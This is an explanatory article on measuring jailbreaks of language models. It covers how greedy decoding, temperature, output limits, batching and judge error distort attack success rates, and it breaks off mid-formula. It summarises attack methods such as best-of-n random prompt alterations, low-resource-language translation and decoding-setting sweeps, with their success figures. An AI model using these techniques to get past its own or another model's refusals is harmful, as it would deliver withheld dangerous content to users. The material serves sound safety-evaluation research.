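# How decoding settings and output length limits distort measured jailbreak success rates

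## What a jailbreak success rate measures

A jailbreak is an input to a language model, or a way of running the model, that gets it to produce content its developers trained it to withhold. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, some of which concerns making weapons, breaking into computers or defrauding people. Developers therefore train the models further to refuse harmful requests. When this works, the model refuses, often with a sentence of apology. A user might attempt a jailbreak by translating the request, placing it in a story, appending a string of characters found by an algorithm, or asking again without changing anything.

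Researchers measure how well jailbreaks work with the attack success rate (ASR). They take a benchmark (a fixed list of harmful requests), put each request to the model in plain or disguised form, collect the responses, and have a judge decide which ones count as successful jailbreaks. The ASR is usually the share of requests that lead to a successful jailbreak, and occasionally the share of responses that count as one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* because one request may get many responses.

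People use attack success rates (ASRs) to rank attacks, compare models and decide whether a defence works. Unlike a model's size, an ASR is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the settings the tester used to generate the answers.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

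$$P(x) = \frac{e^{s(x)}}{\sum_v e^{s(v)}}$$

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate rule, the decoding method, then uses these probabilities to pick a token, as *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) explains. The software appends that token to the text and begins the next step.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A tester who samples can also set a temperature T, which divides every token's score by T before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely token, so greedy decoding is also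 called "temperature 0". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this limit. In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, but *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) reports that some models varied their output even at this setting.

Sampling from the full distribution sometimes draws a very unlikely token, because thousands of them together hold some probability, and one such token can derail the text. Top-k sampling restricts each draw to the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, so the set's size varies from step to step. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a variable set is preferred because a fixed k lets in gibberish when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability and cuts off reasonable options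 when many tokens are about equally likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how much decoding settings matter to a safety test. Suppose a model is given a harmful request and there are four candidates for the first token of its response: "I" (as in "I can't help with that") at 60%, "Sorry" at 25%, "Sure" at 10% and "Here" at 5%. "Sure" and "Here" begin a compliant answer.

| Setting | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | Compliant openings |
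|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Temperature 2 | 42.7% | 27.6% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 29.8% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 70.6% | 29.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 63.2% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 0% | 10.5% |

The model is the same in every row, but greedy decoding never produces a compliant opening, while sampling at temperature 1 produces one about once in every seven responses. The first token doesn't determine the whole response, because each later token is drawn separately and the model can switch between complying and refusing partway through, but the same arithmetic applies at each step.

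Generation stops in one of two ways. Either the model produces an end-of-turn token, a special token that marks its reply as finished, or the reply reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens the tester allows, and the software cuts it off. Deployed systems record which one occurred. *Stop reasons and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists one label for replies that ended naturally, another for replies that hit the limit, and a third for replies declined by a safety classifier, a separate program that monitors the exchange. A tester who saves only the text of each reply loses this information.

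The decoding settings users get vary by product, and some companies don't let users change them. Ollama, a program for running openly available models on one's own computer, has a default temperature of 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues used that value because it is an ordinary setting, not one raised to provoke jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error when a programmer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, so an outside tester cannot request greedy decoding from them. OpenAI seems to have a similar restriction. According to an error message that a programmer posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's user forum, a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1.

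### Two kinds of judge

After the responses are collected, a judge decides which ones count as jailbreaks. The simplest method is refusal-phrase matching, in which a program counts a response as a success if it contains none of the stock phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A content judge looks for harmful material that answers the request. It may be a person, a classifier trained for the task, or another language model following written instructions.

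Under StrongREJECT, one such set of instructions, the judge first decides whether the response is a refusal, which scores 0. If it isn't, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Subtracting 2 from the sum of these ratings and dividing by 8 gives the score. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, so a response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

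Refusal-phrase matching and content judges can disagree almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests on each of three small models. Of the 150 cases, refusal-phrase matching counted 144 as successes (96.0%), while a content judge following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read one model's final responses, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. The higher figure is plainly the less accurate one for this attack, but the 2.7% is also uncertain. The study ran the StrongREJECT instructions on a different language model from the one in the original work, so the original accuracy checks do not carry over.

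### HarmBench's definition

A formal definition of the ASR that includes the decoding settings comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here y is the harmful behaviour requested, and g is the attack method, which produces N prompts x₁ to x_N intended to elicit it. The function f_T is the tested model, which generates T tokens from a prompt with greedy decoding. The judge is a classifier c, which returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. If an attack supplies one prompt per request, the average over all requests is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

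Mazeika and colleagues say they decode greedily because it makes evaluation more efficient and because earlier papers had done the same. If a model always gives the same output to the same prompt, evaluators need only one response per prompt. Each additional response per prompt would add a lot of computation to a comparison of 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. But neither efficiency nor precedent has to do with how people use chatbots. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that greedy decoding is the dominant setup in jailbreak research, and object that chatbots sample their responses to avoid repetition and sound natural.

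Decoding and output length both enter the formula through f_T. Because f_T returns one fixed text, each prompt contributes either 0 or 1. The invented prompt from the table, with its 15% of compliant openings, would most likely count as 0, the same as a prompt the model always refuses. Mazeika and colleagues standardised T at 512 tokens after finding that its value alone could change ASRs by up to 30%. Beyer and colleagues propose letting each response run to its end-of-turn token, as it normally does when people chat with a model. Anthropic's release notes put the maximum output of its recent Claude models at 128,000 tokens, though few replies approach that length.

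### Three meanings of "harmful"

A jailbreak test is supposed to indicate how harmful a model is in use, not just what it writes under greedy decoding, where it takes the most likely token at each of 512 steps. "How harmful" could refer to at least three quantities. Let p be the probability that a single response to a given prompt, sampled under the deployed product's settings, is harmful.

The *per-response rate* is the average of p over all requests in the benchmark. A company would use it to estimate how often its service produces harmful content when someone asks for it once.

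The *any-of-n rate* is the share of requests for which at least one of n responses is harmful. It describes a persistent user, who can regenerate the response after a refusal and needs to succeed only once. If each response to a request is independently harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which can be large even when p is small.

The *all-of-k rate* is the share of requests on which a prompt succeeds in all k trials, so it measures how reliably the prompt works. If responses are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. Monteuuis and colleagues argue for a measure of this type because a prompt that succeeded once by luck may fail on every later attempt, and one that keeps working is more useful to an attacker. One version of their measure sends the prompt to the model k times and requires a harmful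 response each time, which tests the reliability that matters to an attacker. The other repeats only the judging k times, so it tests the consistency of the judge rather than the model.

Two prompts illustrate the gap between these quantities. The first is the prompt from the earlier table. The second is the reverse case, where "Sure" is the most likely first token at 40% and two different refusal openings share the remaining 60%. For simplicity, we assume that the opening determines the outcome, that users sample at temperature 1, and that responses are independent.

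| Prompt | Greedy test | Per-response | Any-of-10 | All-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal likeliest, 15% compliant | 0% | 15% | 80% | about 0% |
| Compliance likeliest, 40% compliant | 100% | 40% | 99% | 0.01% |

Whether a test result understates or overstates a jailbreak's success depends on which quantity it is meant to estimate. For the 15% prompt, the greedy result of 0% understates the per-response rate and understates the persistent user's chances by much more, but it is almost exactly right about reliability. For the 40% prompt, the greedy result of 100% overstates the per-response rate by 60 points and is about right for the persistent user's chances. It greatly overstates reliability, because the prompt would almost never work ten times in a row.

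When a benchmark averages over many requests, the per-response, any-of-10 and all-of-10 rates cannot substitute for one another. Suppose one model complies with each of 100 requests 10% of the time, and a second always complies with ten of them and never with the other ninety. Both have a per-response rate of 10%. The first model has an any-of-10 rate of about 65% and an all-of-10 rate of practically zero, while both rates are 10% for the second. Which model is safer depends on the kind of user being considered.

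### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) generalize this problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They point out that an ASR is an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the probability that a harmful request drawn from some population gets a harmful answer on the first try. A claim that one model is safer than another, or one attack stronger, is about those underlying quantities. Comparing two ASRs is meaningful if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate (*conceptual coherence*) and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately (*measurement validity*).

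Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40% of those on the standard one. If the 65% refers to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the comparison is invalid however many patients took part. They find an equivalent mistake in well-cited work on jailbreaks. One paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack, which varies the decoding settings, and 31% for a rival that optimises a suffix to the prompt. The 89% came from generating 392 responses per request and selecting the one that scored as most harmful, while the 31% came from a single response per request. The paper concluded that its attack was more effective by comparing something close to an any-of-392 rate with a one-response rate.

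A greedy ASR estimates the share of requests for which the output, up to the length limit, is harmful when the model always picks the most likely token. Greedy ASRs from two tests can be meaningfully compared when the tests use the same requests, length limit and judge. It is a mistake to compare a greedy ASR with a sampled one, or to treat it as the rate users will encounter.

Measurement validity can fail even when the quantities being compared match. One reason is that the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts from one benchmark and judged that answering would clearly violate the policy the benchmark relied on in only one case. Another is that the judge may err differently on different models. If the true success rate is a, and the judge correctly flags a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share w of failures, the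 measured rate will average t × a + w × (1 − a). In their worked example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the measured rates are 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second.

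## One greedy response compared with one sampled response

A tester who collects only one response per request has to choose between greedy decoding and sampling. Responses sampled under the users' own settings give an unbiased estimate of the per-response rate when averaged over a benchmark, though with some random error. Greedy decoding has no random error, at least in theory, but it can consistently overestimate or underestimate the rate, depending on how the probability of a harmful response varies across requests.

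### Greedy decoding as a threshold

Whether a model refuses often depends on its first few tokens. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) suggest in *Jailbroken* that this is because refusals rarely follow the start of an answer in training text, so a model that has begun to comply is very likely to continue. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, also cite earlier work in which the signal to comply or refuse formed very early in the response.

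In the simplest case, the model can open its response to each request in only two ways, one refusing and one compliant, and the opening decides the outcome. Greedy decoding picks the more likely opening, so a request with a 0.51 probability of a harmful response counts as a success and one with 0.49 counts as a failure. The greedy ASR is the share of requests with a probability above one half, while the per-response rate is the average of the probabilities.

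In an invented benchmark of ten requests, a weak attack gives six requests a 0.3 probability of a harmful response and the other four a probability of 0.05. None is above one half, so the greedy ASR is 0%, but the per-response rate is (6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05) / 10, or 20%. A strong attack raises the six to 0.7 and leaves the other four at 0.05, so the greedy ASR is 60% and the per-response rate is 44%. Greedy decoding understates the weak attack by 20 points and overstates the strong one by 16. It also makes the strong attack look 60 points better than the weak one, when the difference for users is 24 points.

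The error has a simple formula. With N requests, and pᵢ as the harmful probability of request i:

$$\text{greedy ASR} - \text{per-response rate} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{p_i > 0.5}(1-p_i) \; - \sum_{p_i < 0.5} p_i\right]$$

Each request above the threshold makes the greedy result too high by one minus its success probability, and each one below makes it too low by its success probability. For the strong attack, six requests add 0.3 each and four subtract 0.05 each, so the greedy result is too high by 1.6 successes in ten requests. A tester who has only the greedy responses can't correct for this, because the correction requires the probabilities that greedy decoding discards.

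The same arithmetic gives the ASR at other temperatures. Lowering the temperature pushes every probability away from one half, towards 0 or 1:

| Temperature | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 50.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 44% |

If the threshold account is roughly right, raising the temperature should increase the measured success of attacks that usually fail and reduce it for attacks that usually work.

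Sampling adds noise. With one sampled response to each of the ten requests, the measured ASR has a standard deviation of 12 points under either attack, so a tester could easily get 10% or 30% for the weak attack. This noise shrinks as the benchmark grows. With 510 requests (the size of HarmBench) in the same proportions, the standard deviation is 1.7 points, while the greedy errors are still 20 and 16 points.

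### Where the threshold picture fails

One half is the right threshold only when compliance and refusal each have a single opening token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it can miss the more probable side if that side's probability is spread over several openings. In the previous section's example, the greedy response complied although compliance had only 40% of the probability, because two refusing openings split the other 60%. The reverse can also happen. If "Sure" has 30%, "Here" has 25% and a single refusing token has 45%, the greedy response refuses although 55% of sampled responses would begin by complying.

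The opening doesn't always determine whether the response is harmful either. Suppose a model opens with a compliant sentence 60% of the time, then gives the harmful content 55% of the time and backs out otherwise. Only 33% of sampled responses are harmful (0.6 × 0.55), but greedy decoding takes the more likely branch at both points, so its response counts as a success. The more such turning points a response contains, the less the greedy response resembles a typical sampled one.

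The threshold account also leaves out garbled answers, which aren't refusals but which a content judge still marks as failures. High temperatures produce more garbled text, so they can lower the ASR without making the model refuse more often. Top-k and top-p sampling complicate the account further because they can remove an unlikely opening altogether.

### Plain requests

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the outcome changes when a tester changes only the temperature and the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. The test set contained 876 harmful requests without jailbreak prompts, 491 from an older benchmark called AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. The four models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. All are openly available and small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered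 every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses of at most 512 tokens each.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, acted as judge and labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A request "flips" if its responses don't all get the same label. Over the full set of 20 responses, between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. The next table gives the share that flipped among the five responses at each temperature:

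| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

On average, the flip rate rose from 7.8% under greedy decoding to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Some of these flips were between refusal and partial compliance, which many benchmarks don't distinguish. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average flip rate over all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging partial compliance with refusal instead lowered the rate to 11.4%.

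A higher flip rate doesn't mean a higher ASR, because responses can flip from compliance to refusal as well as from refusal to compliance. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. This fits poorly with the threshold account, under which models that refuse most requests should comply more often as the temperature rises. Larsen suggests that the responses at temperature 1.0 may have been less coherent and so failed to engage with the request, which would not make the models safer in a useful sense.

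Another possible explanation involves requests for copyrighted text. They made up 112 of the 876 requests and had the highest compliance rate of any category, 45.9%, so they probably account for much of the compliance in the experiment. If the models usually granted many of these requests under greedy decoding, sampling would reduce total compliance, as it does for the strong attack in the invented example. The published averages don't separate this effect from incoherence.

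The copyright requests also account for much of the instability. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that definition, 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models' responses seem to vary most when it is debatable whether the request is harmful. A benchmark with few such requests would probably show fewer flips than this one.

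Larsen also tested how reliable a single response is, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge. Under greedy decoding, one response got the same label as the majority of the five greedy responses 98.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one response per request for greedy tests and more for sampled ones.

That advice is sound for a tester who wants to know what the model does under greedy decoding. But the 98.7% compares greedy responses only with one another, so it measures how repeatable the greedy result is, not how well it predicts what users will get when they sample. Using the majority label as the correct answer also reintroduces the threshold. A request that gets a harmful response in two of five samples counts as a refusal, though it should contribute about 40% to the per-response rate.

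### Jailbreak prompts

Most plain requests are well below the threshold. Jailbreak prompts can move them close to it or far beyond it, so the effect of temperature should vary more across jailbreak prompts than across plain requests.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of greedy decoding missing an attack. It tested Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on 50 requests and counted a response as a success only if GPT-4, judging its content, gave it the maximum score. The LAA attack, which uses the model's token probabilities to refine its prompt, had an ASR of 2% (one request) at temperature 0 and 20% (ten requests) at temperature 1. Park and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the attack partly relies on random draws, and note that its inventors reported their own results at temperature 1. The result closely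 resembles the weak attack in the invented example, where many requests had a real chance of a harmful response but almost none were above the threshold.

Park and colleagues mainly studied the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. They compared having no system prompt with five that gave the model a personality, none of them written to affect safety. At temperature 0, LAA's success on Llama-2-7B ranged from 2% to 58% depending on the system prompt, and the gap narrowed as the temperature rose. By contrast, AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts originally written by people, had a success rate between 16% and 18% at temperature 0 whatever the system prompt, and its results varied more at higher temperatures. A third attack, PAIR, stayed between 0% and 18% with no clear trend.

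A threshold could produce both patterns. Suppose six of ten requests have a 0.45 probability of a harmful response under one system prompt and 0.55 under another. The greedy ASR rises from 0% to 60%, while the per-response rate rises by 6 points. If the probability instead rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the greedy ASR stays at 0% while the per-response rate rises by 12 points. Greedy decoding would exaggerate the first difference, as it may have done with LAA, and hide the second, as it may have done with AutoDAN.

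For AutoDAN, Park and colleagues suggest instead that the prompt keeps the model on a fixed course under greedy decoding and that sampling weakens this effect. Estimating the probability of a harmful response to each request under each system prompt would help distinguish the explanations. Either way, a ranking of system prompts by greedy ASR may not hold for users.

In an older check by Wei and colleagues, the results shifted in both directions. They ran their main tests on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at temperature 0 with 32 harmful requests. They then repeated their three best attacks at temperature 1, taking five responses per request. They labelled the outcomes by hand, using "unclear" for responses that were off topic or showed that the model had not understood the prompt.

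| Attack | Harmful, temperature 0 → 1 | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| combination_3 | 94% → 84% | 3% → 7% | 3% → 9% |
| AIM | 75% → 76% | 19% → 19% | 6% → 5% |
| combination_2 | 69% → 74% | 12% → 9% | 19% → 16% |

The strongest attack's success rate fell by 10 points, as the threshold account would suggest, but refusals account for only about 4 of them. The other 6 came from unclear responses, which fits the idea that sampling damages some answers without making the model more cautious. The success rates of the other two attacks hardly changed. One request accounts for about 3 points at temperature 0, so the largest rise amounts to fewer than two requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that their results didn't depend on greedy decoding, which is fair for the ranking of the attacks, but 32 requests were too few to detect a difference of a few points.

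Temperature matters less when an attack nearly always works. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on models that reason about whether a request is safe before answering it. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 had only marginal effects. One attack succeeded consistently, another became slightly less successful, and the success rate of a third varied within a narrow range. We would expect this if the harmful probabilities were close to 1. In the two-opening model, a request with a harmful probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 still has a harmful probability of about 0.95 at temperature 1.6.

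Their greedy setting was slightly unusual because it included a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Two tests that both report "temperature 0" may therefore pick tokens differently.

However, sampling can raise an ASR that is already high. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports a test of models on harmful finance requests at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1. The ASR rose with temperature for most models, including Qwen2.5-32B, which went from 87.4% to 90.1%. The threshold account allows for this if the requests that succeeded under greedy decoding were almost certain to succeed under sampling too. The remaining 12.6% would then need to produce harmful responses only about 21% of the time, on average, to account for the rise.

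The sign therefore depends on the spread of probabilities on both sides of the threshold, which can't be determined from the greedy ASR alone. Larger comparisons haven't produced a simple rule either. Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the tested model's temperature moved the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, while Beyer and colleagues found that success peaked near temperature 1.

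### Why temperature 0 is not fully deterministic

Greedy decoding should give the same response whatever the seed, so none of Larsen's requests should have flipped at temperature 0, but between 4.9% and 12.0% did. Some of the responses themselves differed. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model computes its token scores from many sums, and the hardware doesn't always add the numbers in each sum in the same order.

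Many engineers blamed the variation on the parallel processors inside graphics chips, which may finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that the main cause is instead changes in how busy the server is. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its central argument that running a model normally involves no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

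A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its low-level arithmetic routines (kernels) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on who else is using the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still change when the prompt is in a different one. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws. The older explanation is still partly right, because some software libraries do use order-dependent operations for speed, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

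These differences are so small that they change the greedy token only when the two highest scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. But a response of several hundred tokens offers many chances for a near-tie, and once one token changes, the model generates the rest from different preceding text. *LLM-42* (2026) adds that the small errors also build up across layers and tokens.

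Batching shifts token probabilities at every temperature, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that this affects sampled responses too. The shift should affect ASR much less under sampling than under greedy decoding. If the probability of a compliant opening rises from 49.99% to 50.01%, a greedy failure can become a success, but the success rate per sampled response for that request rises by only 0.02 percentage points.

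#### How often batching changes a refusal

Most changes in a refusal's wording don't turn it into compliance. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. On three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the automatically scored label changed in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of general ability tests. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

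To check whether batching was responsible, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that the automatic scoring had flagged. Standard software reproduced 22 of the changes, and all 22 disappeared with kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

A wider test of 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 in the other direction, so batching did not make these models less safe overall. Kadadekar found that the best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its wording at all. The error is small for most purposes, well below the 18-point difference that temperature made to LAA, but it could matter to a tester trying to show that one model refuses 1% more often than another.

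Testers who control the hardware can remove the variation, but doing so slows text generation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab used kernels of this kind to get identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but lost about 61.5% of its throughput, the text generated per second. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the kernels and reduced the loss to about 34%. Someone who tests a commercial model over the internet can't control how the company batches requests.

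#### Judge noise

Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0 are many times higher than Kadadekar's. The two studies count flips differently, since Larsen recorded a flip if any one of five responses got a different label and treated partial compliance as a separate label. Some of the flips also came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and so could give the same text different labels.

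Larsen isolated the judge's inconsistency by looking only at requests to which a model had given five identical responses, where any flip must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5 7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge.

The true number is probably higher, because the judge can also give different verdicts on responses that differ by only a word or two. If the 5.8% applied to all 876 requests, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips. This estimate is rough because responses that are identical all five times may be easier or harder to judge than the rest.

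Two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed, the flip rate over all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop comes from removing judge errors, but the filter also discards borderline responses, which a model is most likely to produce when its responses really do vary between refusing and complying, so comparing the judges doesn't show how much of the flip rate is judge error.

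## Repeated sampling and best-of-n

A test that gives the model n chances to fail on each request measures the any-of-n rate. Researchers usually call such a test "best-of-n", where "best" means best for the attacker, but they use the name for three different procedures whose results aren't interchangeable.

### Three procedures with one name

A tester can send the same prompt n times without changing anything, like a user who keeps pressing "regenerate." Any extra successes come from random sampling, so greedy decoding yields almost none.

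A tester can also alter the prompt at random before each attempt and take one response to each version. Hughes, Price and colleagues did this with 159 HarmBench requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), making small random changes to spelling and capitalisation. They sampled responses to each request at temperature 1 until a judge flagged one as harmful or they reached 10,000 attempts, and they checked the flagged responses by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the unaltered prompt, to 41% within 100 altered attempts, and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000.

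Altering the prompt worked better than resampling it on three models, where 500 altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 responses to the unaltered prompt. The alterations also partly replace the randomness of sampling. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the 10,000 attempts at temperature 0, the ASR fell by 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A tester using greedy decoding is therefore much less likely to miss a weakness if they vary the prompt.

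The third procedure keeps the prompt fixed, varies decoding settings such as temperature, top-k and top-p, and takes the most harmful response. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues as an earlier example. The 89% ASR that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised came from this kind of test, with 392 responses per request. The procedure is useful for testing models that people run on their own computers, where they can choose any settings. It is less informative about a product with fixed settings, because some of the harmful responses may come from settings that users cannot select.

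### Why the per-response rate isn't enough

If each response to a request is independently harmful with probability p, then n responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that k responses are all harmful is pᵏ. With more responses, the first chance rises and the second falls. If p = 10%, at least one of a hundred responses will be harmful 99.997% of the time. Even if p = 90%, ten responses will all be harmful only 35% of the time.

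The independence assumption is reasonable when every attempt starts from the same prompt in a new conversation. It fails when a user repeats the request within one conversation, because the earlier refusal is in the model's context. It also fails for attacks that revise the prompt based on earlier responses.

A prompt that has worked once may have a low p. Hughes and colleagues took altered prompts that had produced a harmful response and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, the average share of harmful responses ranged from 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt with p = 46% would succeed ten times in a row only 0.04% of the time. At temperature 0, the prompts tended to succeed consistently or fail consistently, as expected from the threshold account in the previous section. A reliability test such as the one Monteuuis and colleagues propose would therefore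 give misleadingly high results for some of these prompts if the tester used greedy decoding.

Over a whole benchmark, the any-of-n rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ across requests, so models with the same per-response rate can have very different any-of-n rates, as the two invented models in the first section did. With a per-response rate of 1%, for example, the any-of-100 rate is 63% if every request has p = 0.01, but 1% if 1% of the requests have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0.

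If the average per-response success rate is m, the any-of-n rate must be between m and 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. It is highest when every request has the same success probability p, because the graph of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ against p rises steeply at first and then flattens. It is lowest when some requests always succeed and the rest always fail. The all-of-k rate is instead lowest, at mᵏ, when all requests are alike, and highest, at m, when some always succeed and the rest always fail.

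The same reasoning helps explain why new versions of a prompt are more useful than repeated responses to one version. Suppose half the altered versions of a request have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0. Ten responses to a single version succeed 45% of the time, because half the time the attacker is stuck with a useless prompt. Ten versions with one response each succeed 65% of the time. The general formula for N versions with M responses each appears in Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, where the angle brackets denote an average over altered versions of one request:

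$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-\Big[\big\langle (1-p)^M \big\rangle\Big]^N$$

Biroli calculates that N and M contribute about equally while M is small, but that as M grows, further responses to the same version bring diminishing returns.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring an any-of-1,000 rate directly on 159 requests can take 159,000 responses, so testers want to estimate it from fewer. They can simply collect 100 responses per request, use the share of harmful ones as p, and put it into the formula. This works badly for requests that rarely succeed. If p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 responses is harmful. The tester then estimates p as zero and predicts no success for any number of attempts, even though the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.3%.

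Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how p is distributed across the benchmark. They assume it follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many requests close to p = 0, and a small β puts many close to p = 1.

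To find the share of requests that survive n attempts, we average (1 − p)ⁿ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ⁿ just raises the second exponent by n, so the integral has the same form as before, with β + n in place of β:

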